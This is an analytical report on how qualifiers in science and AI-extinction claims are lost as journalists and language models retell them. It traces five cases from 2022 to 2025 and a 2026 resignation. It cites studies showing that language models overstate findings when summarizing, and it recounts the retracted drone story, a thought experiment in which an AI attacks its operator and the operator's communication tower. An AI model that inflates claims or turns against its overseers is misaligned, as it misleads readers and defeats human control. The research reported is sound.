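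Unlike editors, the people in these experiments had no deadline, no headline to write and no need to attract readers. In the spoken chains they worked from memory, but a journalist usually has the text on screen and can copy a quotation exactly. *From Storytelling to Facebook* points out that chain experiments test what people take in and can reproduce, whereas sharing online depends on whether they choose to pass something on.

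The starting material was different too. The articles about triclosan and nuclear energy gave both benefits and dangers, so people retelling them could leave out the reassuring half. An extinction claim has no reassuring half, but its probability and conditions soften it. The experiments did not track such qualifiers separately.

### From press release to news story

The best evidence about working journalists comes from health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the research papers they described and the 668 resulting news stories.

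They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice more direct than the paper's, claims of cause and effect where the study had found only a correlation, and conclusions about people drawn from research on animals or cells. They rated causal claims on a seven-step scale, on which saying that drinking wine "is associated with" cancer ranks below saying it "might increase" the risk, which ranks below saying it "increases" the risk.

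Between 33% and 40% of the press releases went further than the papers they described, depending on the kind of exaggeration. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. By a rough calculation from the sample sizes, about 70% of the stories with exaggerated causal claims followed releases that already had them.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. Two of the three results held:

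| Share of news stories that exaggerate | 2011, release exaggerated | 2011, release did not | 2014–15, release exaggerated | 2014–15, release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Animal or cell research applied to people | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |

The result for advice may have failed because the category was poor. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a careful journalist may add that readers shouldn't eat too much. If the paper didn't include that warning, the coders had to count it as exaggerated advice.

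*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, another replication, covered 534 releases from scientific journals, and Bratton and colleagues describe its results as broadly similar. They also report that a Dutch replication covering 129 university releases found the same strong link between releases and news.

A correlation can't prove that the release caused the exaggeration, since a journalist who read only the paper might have exaggerated in the same way. But other research suggests that press releases are the main source of science news. Sumner and colleagues did not blame press officers alone, because universities rarely issue a release without the scientists' approval. If AI reporters work as health reporters do, the newspapers that put the risk of extinction "on a par with" nuclear war in 2023 probably took the comparison from the Center for AI Safety's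 press release.

Exaggerating in press releases did not consistently bring universities more news coverage. In 2011, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims got at least one news story, against 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The replication found no gain either, but in the Dutch study exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. Caveats were rare, but Sumner and colleagues found no sign that they put journalists off, so press offices may have gained nothing by leaving them out. Of the releases with a caveat about a causal claim, 69% got coverage, against 51% of those without, though the numbers were small.

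Exaggeration in press releases may have started to decline. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports a fall in exaggerated causal claims after research on health news appeared. The research may have caused the fall, but the timing alone can't establish that.

All these studies use the original paper as the baseline, but the paper may itself be wrong. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* cites a review of the 50 health studies shared most online, which found that 34% of the studies and 48% of the media articles about them overstated the evidence for a causal link.

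### Lost and added certainty

A writer can also change how sure a claim sounds. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021) used software to rate the certainty of 6,586 findings that appeared both in a paper's abstract and in an American news story. On average, the news versions were less certain than the abstracts, although earlier research had suggested that journalists remove doubt.

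Journalists replaced exact figures with phrases such as "roughly", and they often dropped the scientists' own expressions of doubt, such as "we suspect". For extinction claims, dropping the doubt would be the more serious change because it obscures whose belief the claim is, as when Newsweek's headline left out Christiano's "I think".

The method matched findings by shared words, so it missed heavily rephrased ones. It also relied on verbs such as "find" and "conclude" to identify findings in news stories. It was poor at recognising doubt about a condition, so it provides little evidence of how often news stories keep the "if" in a claim.

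These results don't contradict those on health news, because a claim's confidence and its strength are different. If a paper says wine "is associated with" cancer and a newspaper says it "might cause" cancer, the newspaper sounds less sure but makes a stronger, causal claim. Sumner and colleagues would code the change as exaggeration, although later research that Bratton and colleagues cite found that readers don't reliably distinguish between such phrases.

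*Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (Wright, Pei and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a claim that weakens and then strengthens. A paper reported that eating more magnesium "is associated with" a lower risk of stroke, heart failure, diabetes and death. A news story said that magnesium-rich foods "may have health benefits". A tweet said "#Magnesium saves lives".

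Wright and colleagues trained software to estimate how much a finding had changed and ran it on a large collection of stories and tweets. Press releases and science and technology outlets changed findings less than general news outlets did. On Twitter, organisations' accounts reported findings more faithfully than verified users and users with many followers did. This is the closest there is to evidence that trade outlets would repeat a technical claim more accurately than a general newspaper, though science magazines are not trade magazines.

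*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) examined 1.1 million pairs of findings and found that journalists toned down findings from abstracts but tended to overstate those from limitations sections, where researchers explain what their results can't show. Scientists may write more cautiously in those sections, which would make any plain retelling look bolder. Either way, a study that checks news only against abstracts will miss some of the changes. Similarly, a researcher who checks an extinction headline against only the most quoted sentence of a talk may miss conditions the speaker gave later.

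### Retelling by software

Language models now summarise and rewrite text that people used to retell. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. It looked for three changes that make a finding broader: dropping a quantity ("some patients" becomes "patients"), moving from past to present tense ("reduced" becomes "reduces") and turning a description into a recommendation.

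One trial found that certain doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients and left out the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period.

When summarizing research, Llama 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. For 100 medical articles, the researchers also compared the models' summaries with experts' summaries, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' versions. The experts were writing for other doctors, so the gap might be smaller if the comparison were with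 newspaper summaries. The study also counts a change of tense as a broader conclusion, even when the evidence supports it.

Instructing the models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Most of the newer models did worse than the older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that this may be because developers train models on human ratings and raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers.

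All ten models date from early 2025 or before. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested more recent ones, including versions of Gemini 3.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.5, though mostly small models rather than the most capable of 2026. They asked each model to paraphrase single sentences from Wright and colleagues' collection of scientific findings or to rewrite them as if for the New York Times.

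The paraphrases changed how certain the sentence sounded in 37.5% to 64% of cases. In the newspaper versions, the share rose to about 75% for Gemini and Claude, partly because they used phrases from science journalism, such as "Scientists have discovered". The smallest GPT-5.4 model usually kept the original "We find" and changed the certainty in 44% of cases. Across tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. Pei and Jurgens found the opposite for journalists, although the two teams measured certainty differently.

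Belem and colleagues used another language model as the judge. They checked its ratings against those of 129 people, who often disagreed with one another. Its ratings matched the group's average better than a typical person's did, so the overall direction of the results is more trustworthy than any exact percentage.

In one study, researchers had AI models paraphrase their own paraphrases. The changes built up over repeated rounds with medical sentences. Claude 4.5 Haiku raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. Better instructions reduced the problem but did not remove it.

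*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) also found that when models repeatedly translated a text between languages, distortion grew with the length of the chain and often with the number of languages or models involved. Tighter instructions and less random wording reduced the distortion. Warnings about AI cross languages too, as Christiano's did when a Ukrainian site rewrote a Futurism story.

Instructions may also explain why some earlier experiments made models look reliable. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined a study in which 15 model agents had passed on a message with little loss. The original researchers had told the agents to pass it on "as accurately as possible", and without that instruction the meaning drifted significantly faster. This work and Peters and Chin-Yee's measured different things, so their results need not conflict. A summary can stay close to the overall meaning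 of a text while dropping a qualifier such as "among the patients studied".

### How quickly a qualifier disappears

Small losses add up as a claim is retold. If each writer works only from the previous version and has an 80% chance of keeping a qualifier such as "if governments do nothing", the chance that the qualifier survives four retellings is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. It is more likely to be lost than kept, even though no writer was especially careless.

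The 0.8 is an assumption, though it matches the 20% loss per step that Moussaïd and colleagues found once their chains had stabilized. Jagiello and Hills found a loss of about 36%. At that rate, the 0.8 would become 0.64, and 17% would remain after four steps.

The most obvious omission here is that writers sometimes go back to the source. Suppose that after the first retelling one writer in four works from the original instead of the previous story, and that every writer still has a 0.8 probability of keeping the qualifier if it appears in the version they work from. The chance that a given version contains it is then 0.8 × (0.25 + 0.75 × the chance for the version before). This is 56% after four retellings and never falls below 50%, however long the chain gets.

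| Retellings | Each writer keeps it 80% of the time | Each writer keeps it 64% of the time | 80%, and one writer in four returns to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 64% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% | 68% |
| 4 | 41% | 17% | 56% |
| 8 | 17% | 3% | 51% |

A qualifier is probably not equally likely to survive each retelling. In the triclosan chains and in the models' rewriting of scientific findings, the first retellings distorted the message most. A direct quotation can preserve a qualifier through several retellings, and an editor short of space can cut it immediately.

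A claim may also have several qualifiers, such as a probability, a date and a condition. If each has a 41% chance of surviving four retellings, independently of the others, all three survive about 7% of the time. But qualifiers often share a sentence, and a writer who cuts that sentence removes them all. If they were always kept or cut together, all three would survive 41% of the time.

News tends to branch out from one source to many outlets rather than pass from one outlet to the next. If a wire service drops a condition from a claim and 50 newspapers print its story, readers see 50 versions without the condition, but only one writer removed it.

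## Five claims traced from source to headline, 2022 to 2025

The retelling experiments suggest that a warning about AI will lose its qualifiers on the way to the public. Five claims from 2022 to 2025 are documented well enough to check. They came from two surveys, a television interview, a military conference and an economics article, and readers can compare each source with later versions from news outlets, campaigners and, in one case, software. The claims are no longer current, and the surveys are a poor guide to what researchers think in late 2026.

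### "Half of AI researchers" and a 10% chance of extinction

In the summer of 2022 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, emailed a survey to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. According to the group's *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 738 replied, a response rate of 17%.

One question asked respondents to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They split 100% between five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for that outcome was 5%, and the mean was 14% because some people gave much higher figures. A quarter of respondents put it at 0%, and 48% put it at 10% or more.

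AI Impacts also put narrower questions to random subsets of respondents. One group of 149 people estimated the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median was 5%. Another group of 162 estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second figure should have been no higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. AI Impacts thought the difference might be noise, since different people answered each question, or that a specific scenario might seem more likely than a vague one. Noise could easily explain it, because people answer such questions in round numbers, so a few more answers of 10% and a few fewer of 5% can move the median from 5% to 10%.

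By 2023 a popular version of the claim was that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a fact-check for the site Warp News, Sundin names the physicist Max Tegmark, the technology critic Tristan Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among those who repeated it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also published a fact-check of it.

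The popular version used the higher of the two medians, presented the respondents as the whole field, and left out both disempowerment and the mechanism, the failure of control. Without disempowerment, a claim about a catastrophe that some humans might survive became a claim about extinction. The people Sundin names are campaigners and authors, so a journalist who quoted one of them exactly would still have passed on the altered version.

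"Half of AI researchers" refers to about 81 of the 162 people who answered the question. Critics often object that this is too few, but AI Impacts chose the subset at random, and a random sample of that size has a margin of error of only about eight percentage points. Some critics also thought that most respondents had skipped the question. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that most questions are shown to only a fraction of respondents. In the 2023 round, on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

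The more serious gap is the 83% who never replied, whose views are unknown. That makes "half of AI researchers" an overstatement, but Sundin's flat "No" also goes too far. The survey can't establish that fewer than half of all researchers hold the view, and 48% of those who answered the broader question put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10% or more.

The 2023 survey replaced these figures. AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 researchers who had published in six venues, and 2,778 (15%) responded. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded, so "half" was about right for one wording but well above the result for another.

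Most headlines about the 2023 survey used the median instead. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the January 2024 coverage as variations on one theme, that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. IT Brew, a newsletter for IT workers, called the 5% an "average estimate" in *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024). In the 2022 data the mean was nearly three times the median, so readers who took "average" to mean the mean could have been badly misled. Scientific American's headline has a similar fault. The line beneath it suggests that the survey "may have been biased toward an alarmist perspective", but the headline leaves out the "may".

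Grace's best reply to the charge of bias is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the result. The invitation also described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which gave worried researchers no special reason to open it. Grace is defending her own survey, and her checks cannot show what the 85% who did not take part think, but there is little evidence of a large alarmist bias.

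Grace's team ran the survey again in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon" when she wrote the FAQ. She also compares it with a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was 53% larger but had a 4% response rate. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Because forecasts can change this quickly, anyone who now quotes the 5% or the 10% as what researchers think should give the year of the figure.

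### The 42% of chief executives

In June 2023 Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, surveyed 119 chief executives at a virtual summit and gave the results to CNN. The closest thing to a public source is CNN's own story, Egan's *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*. It reports that 34% of the executives said AI could destroy humanity in ten years, 8% said five years, and 58% said it could never happen and they were "not worried".

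The 42% is about 50 executives, and the 8% is about ten. The question was about what AI could do, so an executive who thought the odds were one in a million could honestly have been among the 42%. The three reported answers add up to 100%, which leaves no category for an executive who thought AI could destroy humanity in 30 years.

CNN reported a second question that makes the result harder to interpret. Asked about the potential catastrophe of AI, 42% said it was overstated and 58% said it was not. If 58% also said AI could never destroy humanity, at least 16% must have given both answers. Perhaps they were thinking of a smaller or later catastrophe. The survey is weak evidence of what executives believed, even when reporters copied its figures correctly.

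Business and technology outlets picked up the story within days. Fortune's *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) rounded 42% up to "almost half" and replaced "say" with "fear". The article gives all three shares, and the headline also quotes Yann LeCun calling an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". Gizmodo's *42% of CEOs Think AI Will Destroy Humanity* changed "could" to "will", which turned a possibility into a prediction. Its text returns to "could" but softens the reported "never" of the other 58% to "aren't particularly worried".

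In the business magazine Entrepreneur, Tsipursky's column *Industry's Top CEOs Say AI Has The Potential to Destroy Humanity* called the result "a stark warning from the titans of industry" and left out the 58% majority. He had almost certainly seen the figure in CNN's story, because his column repeats CNN's misspellings of the surnames of Walmart's Doug McMillon and Coca-Cola's James Quincey and has a sentence that matches CNN's almost word for word. Fortune and Gizmodo spelled both names correctly.

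Shared wording also shows that one outlet drew on an intermediate source it did not credit. CNN had described the executives as a cross-section of business. Futurism instead wrote of "a diverse cross-section of Fortune 500 companies" whose chiefs thought AI "might" destroy humanity. *42 CEOs think AI might destroy humanity this decade*, in the Pakistani daily The Express Tribune, uses the same phrase in its opening but replaces "might" with "will". It credits only CNN.

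The Express Tribune made the most errors. Its headline changed the 42% to 42 people, and the line below says that a "vast majority" of chief executives believe AI can destroy humanity, though the article reports that 58% said it would not happen. The phrase "this decade" also shortens a forecast that ran to 2033. This article, Gizmodo's and Tsipursky's carry no corrections.

### Matt Clifford's two years

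At the start of June 2023, days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, Matt Clifford gave an interview to the British channel TalkTV. Clifford was advising the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on a new government taskforce for AI. The technology trade site Verdict published the fullest version of his words, under the headline *AI could kill many humans in next two years*. He said biological weapons and cyberattacks "could kill many humans – not all humans", judging by "where we would expect models to be in two years' time".

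Clifford was therefore making a catastrophe claim. His two-year estimate was for when AI models would be good enough to help someone carry out such an attack, and he gave no date for the deaths. Separately, he put AI overtaking human intelligence in two years at the "bullish end of the spectrum".

The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023), published on 5 June, got most of this right. Its headline keeps the link to weapons, and its opening sentence says AI could be "behind advances" that kill many people. The next morning, McShane's (2023) *AI could become powerful enough to create weapons and 'kill many humans'*, on the website of the radio station LBC, opened with almost the same sentence, so both probably used the same news agency's text. But LBC's picture caption says AI systems could "kill many humans" within two years and doesn't mention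 weapons. Verdict's headline also leaves out the weapons, and its opening adds that society may have two years "to save the world".

Hindhaugh (2023), writing for the English-language site Euro Weekly News, went further, calling the interview "chilling" and saying Clifford had "admitted" AI could be able to kill humans in a few years. The picture caption, "AI could wipe out humans warn experts", turned one adviser into several experts and a claim that explicitly excluded the death of everyone into an extinction claim.

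Clifford responded on Twitter that the short- and long-term risks were real but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance". IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk*, on the website of a British engineering institution, also reports him saying that the headlines did not reflect his views. His complaint is only partly fair. He did say that AI could kill many humans and did mention two years, so the milder headlines mostly compressed what he said. The complaint applies much better to the Euro Weekly News caption.

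Verdict included Clifford's reply but may have introduced an error that made him sound less worried. It reports that he saw a "zero" percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, which seems inconsistent with his statement that the long-term risks are real. A missing "not" would explain this, since "not zero" is a common answer to that question, but only the recording could confirm it. If so, the article exaggerated the near-term danger while wrongly reporting that he saw no chance of extinction.

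### The drone that killed its operator

The fourth claim, though not about extinction, spread because it seemed to describe an AI system that had turned on the people in charge of it, an example that extinction claims lack.

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in late May 2023. According to PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, he described a simulated test in which an AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy missile sites, with a human giving the final order. In his account, training had reinforced destroying the sites, so when the operator said no, the drone attacked the operator. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

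The society included the story in its online report of the event. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, traced a widely shared tweet to a screenshot of that report in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*. The War Zone, a defence news site, added the Terminator reference in *Artificial intelligence enabled drone went full Terminator in Air Force test*.

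On 2 June the society added a notice to its report. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said. The Air Force instead said that reporters had taken the remarks "out of context", according to Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone 'Attacked' Operator*.

Hamilton's explanation fits the evidence better. The society's report had presented the test as something that happened, and outlets that repeated it were faithful to their source. Checking the seven elements against that source would have found little wrong apart from the Terminator. Only a call to the Air Force could have caught the mistake, which was that an imagined mechanism had been presented as an observed one.

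The correction met some suspicion. The Daily Beast's *Air Force now claims its simulated AI drone didn't try to kill* described Hamilton as "backtracking", and its headline still refers to a simulated drone, as if there had been a simulation. Readers who already distrusted the military could take the denial as a cover-up, much as Kasperson and colleagues warned that reassurance can backfire. The retraction took an example away from people who worry that AI will resist human control, but it didn't refute their argument. Hamilton's notice called the scenario plausible, and they had already made their case without the drone.

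### The income chart with an extinction line

The chart first appeared in June 2025 in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a short article by Wynne and Derr, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, one of the 12 regional banks in the US central banking system. It plots American economic output per person since 1870, which has grown by about 1.9% a year, and then continues to 2050 along four lines.

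Two of the lines are close together. One extends the old trend, and the other adds 0.3 percentage points of growth a year for a decade, a difference of only a few thousand dollars per person by 2050. Wynne and Derr call this the "more reasonable" scenario. The other two lines show versions of the singularity, the idea that AI will surpass human intelligence and cause rapid, unpredictable change. Output soars in the benign version, while in the other, machines turn malevolent, humanity dies out and the line drops to zero.

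Wynne and Derr label both singularity lines hypothetical and see little evidence for putting "much weight on either of these extreme scenarios". They assign no probability to any line, and they add in a closing note that the views are their own and not the bank's. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, complained that neither extreme line comes from a model or even a spreadsheet. He is right, and the extinction line doesn't quite make sense as economics either. Output per person is total output divided by population, so it is undefined when there are no people. The line is a symbol of the end of the world drawn on an income chart, and under SARF we would expect it to spread more widely than the green line next to it.

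*Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*, an article on the personal finance site Moneywise, reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark shared the chart, the Financial Times cited it and Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank built a client note around it. The headline puts extinction first, but the article explains all four lines on the chart, repeats the original caveat about the extreme ones and quotes the disclaimer. It concludes that the most plausible future is a small bump on a 150-year line.

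Other versions omitted the caveat. Rogelberg (2026), in *AI's productivity gains are years away*, a story about Reid also at Fortune, described the chart as "data" from the Dallas Fed "showing three outcomes for the future of AI", the third being human extinction. A reader would not learn that the extinction outcome was drawn by hand, or that the chart's authors gave it little weight. It is unclear whether the caveat was lost in Reid's remarks or in the write-up. Aigazine's *Fed charts AI's economic impact through 2050* said that the Fed was "openly modeling" catastrophic decline, which gets both the speaker and the method wrong.

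The biggest change came on social media. In February 2026 an X account called @kimmonismus posted that a graph in the *Financial Times* showed a "50% chance that humanity will be wiped out" and a 50% chance of abundance. gentic.news' *FT's AI Risk Chart Sparks Debate* (2026), a machine-written summary of the post, put the 50% in its headline. The summary does not mention the Dallas Fed, so the link to Wynne and Derr's chart is an inference. It is a strong one, because Moneywise reports that the *Financial Times* cited their chart, and Aigazine reports that Chubby, the name @kimmonismus posts under, had highlighted it.

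The chart's two dramatic lines had come to be presented as equally likely outcomes, though nothing in the chart supports this. The chart also left out other possible futures. Moneywise notes that Reid had raised the possibility that AI would be "a damp squib", with a deflating bubble and hardly any gain in productivity.

The software generated a good deal of support for the 50% figure, though it had not invented the number. Its output suggested that the figure might reflect surveys of AI researchers, then discussed what investors should do if it were "genuine", such as buying new insurance products. The output also included the objection that 50% might be unjustified and alarmist, but directed it at the Financial Times. Given a false number and a respected name, summarising software can generate several paragraphs of plausible reasoning about why the number matters, which can do more damage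 than dropping a qualifier.

### Corrections and their reach

The drone story had the most complete correction. The source published a notice, the speaker admitted the mistake, fact-checkers explained it, and The War Zone added an update to its article. Yet the words "full Terminator" are still in that article's web address, and on 5 June, three days after the notice, PolitiFact was checking Instagram posts that repeated the story. People who return to a corrected web page can see the correction, but screenshots of the old version don't include it.

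The other corrections were more scattered. Clifford's reply appeared in at least two outlets for technical readers, Verdict and the IET. Fact-checkers objected to "half of AI researchers", but their objections were partly wrong, and Grace wrote a long FAQ to answer them. The income chart needed no correction because the original article included the caveat. The November 2025 revision only added references to earlier work.

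Nobody in these cases counted how many people saw a correction and how many saw only the claim. The available numbers are about the readership of frightening stories. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes a since-deleted tweet by a Guardian journalist, who said an article on worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. It also quotes Ian Hogarth, whose Financial Times essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the paper's website that day. The Freethink article attacks alarmist coverage and its examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that finance readers click on these stories too. Corrections don't attract readers in the same way, so outlets have less to gain from promoting them.

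| Claim | Outlet type | Change | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction | Campaigners and authors | Survey respondents became the whole field; disempowerment and loss of control disappeared | Fact-checks by Sundin and Melanie Mitchell; newer survey in 2023 |
| 42% of chief executives say AI could destroy humanity | Finance and business (Taylor, Tsipursky); technology (Gizmodo, Futurism); general daily (The Express Tribune) | "Could" became "will"; 42% became 42 people; one column left out the 58% | None on Gizmodo's, Tsipursky's or The Express Tribune's articles |
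| AI could help kill many people, given models expected in two years | Trade (Verdict); general news (The Irish Times, McShane, Hindhaugh) | Weapons disappeared from some headlines and captions; "many" became all humans in one caption | Clifford's reply on Twitter, which Verdict and IET reported |
| A drone killed its operator in a simulation | Defence press (The War Zone), then general news and social media | A thought experiment became a test, starting at the source | Notice from the conference host on 2 June 2023; fact-checks |
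| Extinction is one line on a chart of future income | Finance (Rogelberg, Moneywise); automated summary (gentic.news) | Caveat disappeared at Fortune; two scenarios became 50% each on X | None on Rogelberg's or gentic.news' articles |

The table can't show how common such errors are. These cases attracted attention because the reporting went wrong, and fact-checkers don't write about accurate reports. The table also can't show which types of outlet are more accurate. Fortune and Moneywise both write for people interested in money, but they handled the same chart quite differently, and there are too few articles of each type to say which was typical.

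## One warning in many outlets, September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons in a series of X posts. Within hours, Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. By Thursday, wire services, hardware sites, business papers, a gossip site and a magazine for human resources managers had covered the exchange. The outlets' versions are easier to compare than those of the five older claims because they started from the same few sentences at about the same time.

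### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large body of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that is smarter than the best human minds. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* includes the passage that most outlets quoted, in which Coxon wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit their fear in private.

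Hubinger agreed: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He gave his own odds in a separate sentence: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also called the risk from existing models "low" and worried that AI might soon improve itself until it threatened humanity, according to a BBC report reproduced in *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), a post on the technology discussion site Slashdot.

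Coxon's colleague Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps in the next few years. Nolan (2026) noted in the Fortune story *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks was posting in a personal capacity. Joe Benton, another colleague and a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

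| Element | Coxon | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Departing pretraining researcher | Current head of alignment science |
| Whose belief | The people building AI | "We", then his own for the odds |
| Outcome | Death of "us all" | Death of all humans |
| Probability | "Could" | More than 10% |
| Time span | By the end of the decade | Within ten years |
| Conditions | None in the sentence | None in the reply |
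| Mechanism | Superhuman systems that can hack anything and gain power | None beyond self-improvement |

Neither Coxon nor Hubinger gave the odds of extinction by 2030. Coxon gave an early date without odds, and Hubinger's odds were for a later date.

### "This decade" and "the next decade"

Coxon's deadline falls around 2030, and Hubinger's ten years run to September 2036. The two phrases sound alike, and at least six outlets confused them.

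Axios combined Hubinger's "all humans" with Coxon's date in its opening sentence, which said three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Hubinger's actual words appear a few lines below. Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026), a rewrite that credits Axios, repeated the mistake. A machine-written summary of Sriram's *AI to kill humans?* (2026) on the technology site tech2 also made it.

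The largest change was in an Auton AI News headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026). It combines Hubinger's 10% figure with Coxon's 2030 date and attributes both to Coxon. The bullet points beneath the headline attribute each claim to the man who made it.

A rough calculation shows how much the date matters. If Hubinger meant exactly 10% over ten years and the danger is the same every year, the chance of extinction in the 4.3 years to the end of 2030 would be 1 − 0.9^0.43, or a little over 4%. The figure in Chen's headline is more than twice that. Hubinger may expect the danger to come early or late, so nobody can work out his figure for 2030 from what he posted.

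Two outlets made the opposite mistake and gave Coxon a later deadline. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, on the site HotHardware, attributed Hubinger's ten-year deadline to him. Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, at the left-wing British site Novara Media, put "within a decade" inside quotation marks in the headline, though Coxon didn't write it and her story quotes him correctly. These two errors would be hard to explain if writers had simply wanted the most frightening version, but confusion between two similar phrases accounts for all six errors.

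### "Could kill" and "kills"

Hubinger said in one sentence that AI could kill everyone and gave his odds in the next. Headline writers combined the two. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) is typical, and the BBC used similar wording. Taken literally, a 10% chance that AI "could" kill everyone means a 10% chance that it becomes able to, which is a weaker claim than a 10% chance that it does.

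Hubinger almost certainly meant the stronger claim, because giving odds on a mere possibility would be strange. Writers who changed the verb were therefore closer to his meaning than those who copied it. One example is Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, on the San Francisco news site SFist. The 10% in this headline still expresses doubt, whereas Gizmodo's headline on the chief executives' survey expressed none after the site changed "could" to "will".

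Maxwell's headline dropped "more than", which turned Hubinger's minimum into an estimate. Someone who thought the odds were 40% could also have written ">10%". The page's description adds that the danger exists "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger's reply doesn't contain. At Axios, Scribner was vaguer, writing of a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade, which could mean one in a billion.

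### Wire services, broadcasters and radio

The mildest account came from the Associated Press (AP), a wire service. In *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, published on the website of the American public broadcaster PBS, Huamani (2026) wrote that some people working on AI believe it "could threaten human life" by the end of the decade. Coxon had written more broadly of "the people building AI" and of everyone's death. The story doesn't mention Hubinger or his odds. The next morning Fortune published a longer AP version, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, which adds that two current Anthropic employees agreed with Coxon but doesn't specify on what.

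Another wire service, Agence France-Presse, included the odds. The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026) carried its story with Hubinger's figure and the correct ten years, though it called him a "safety executive" when he is a team leader. Whether a local paper's readers saw a probability could therefore depend on which wire service it used. Singer and Endreny found that wire stories had the fewest serious errors, and AP's story would do well by that measure, because almost everything in it is correct and its main fault is omission.

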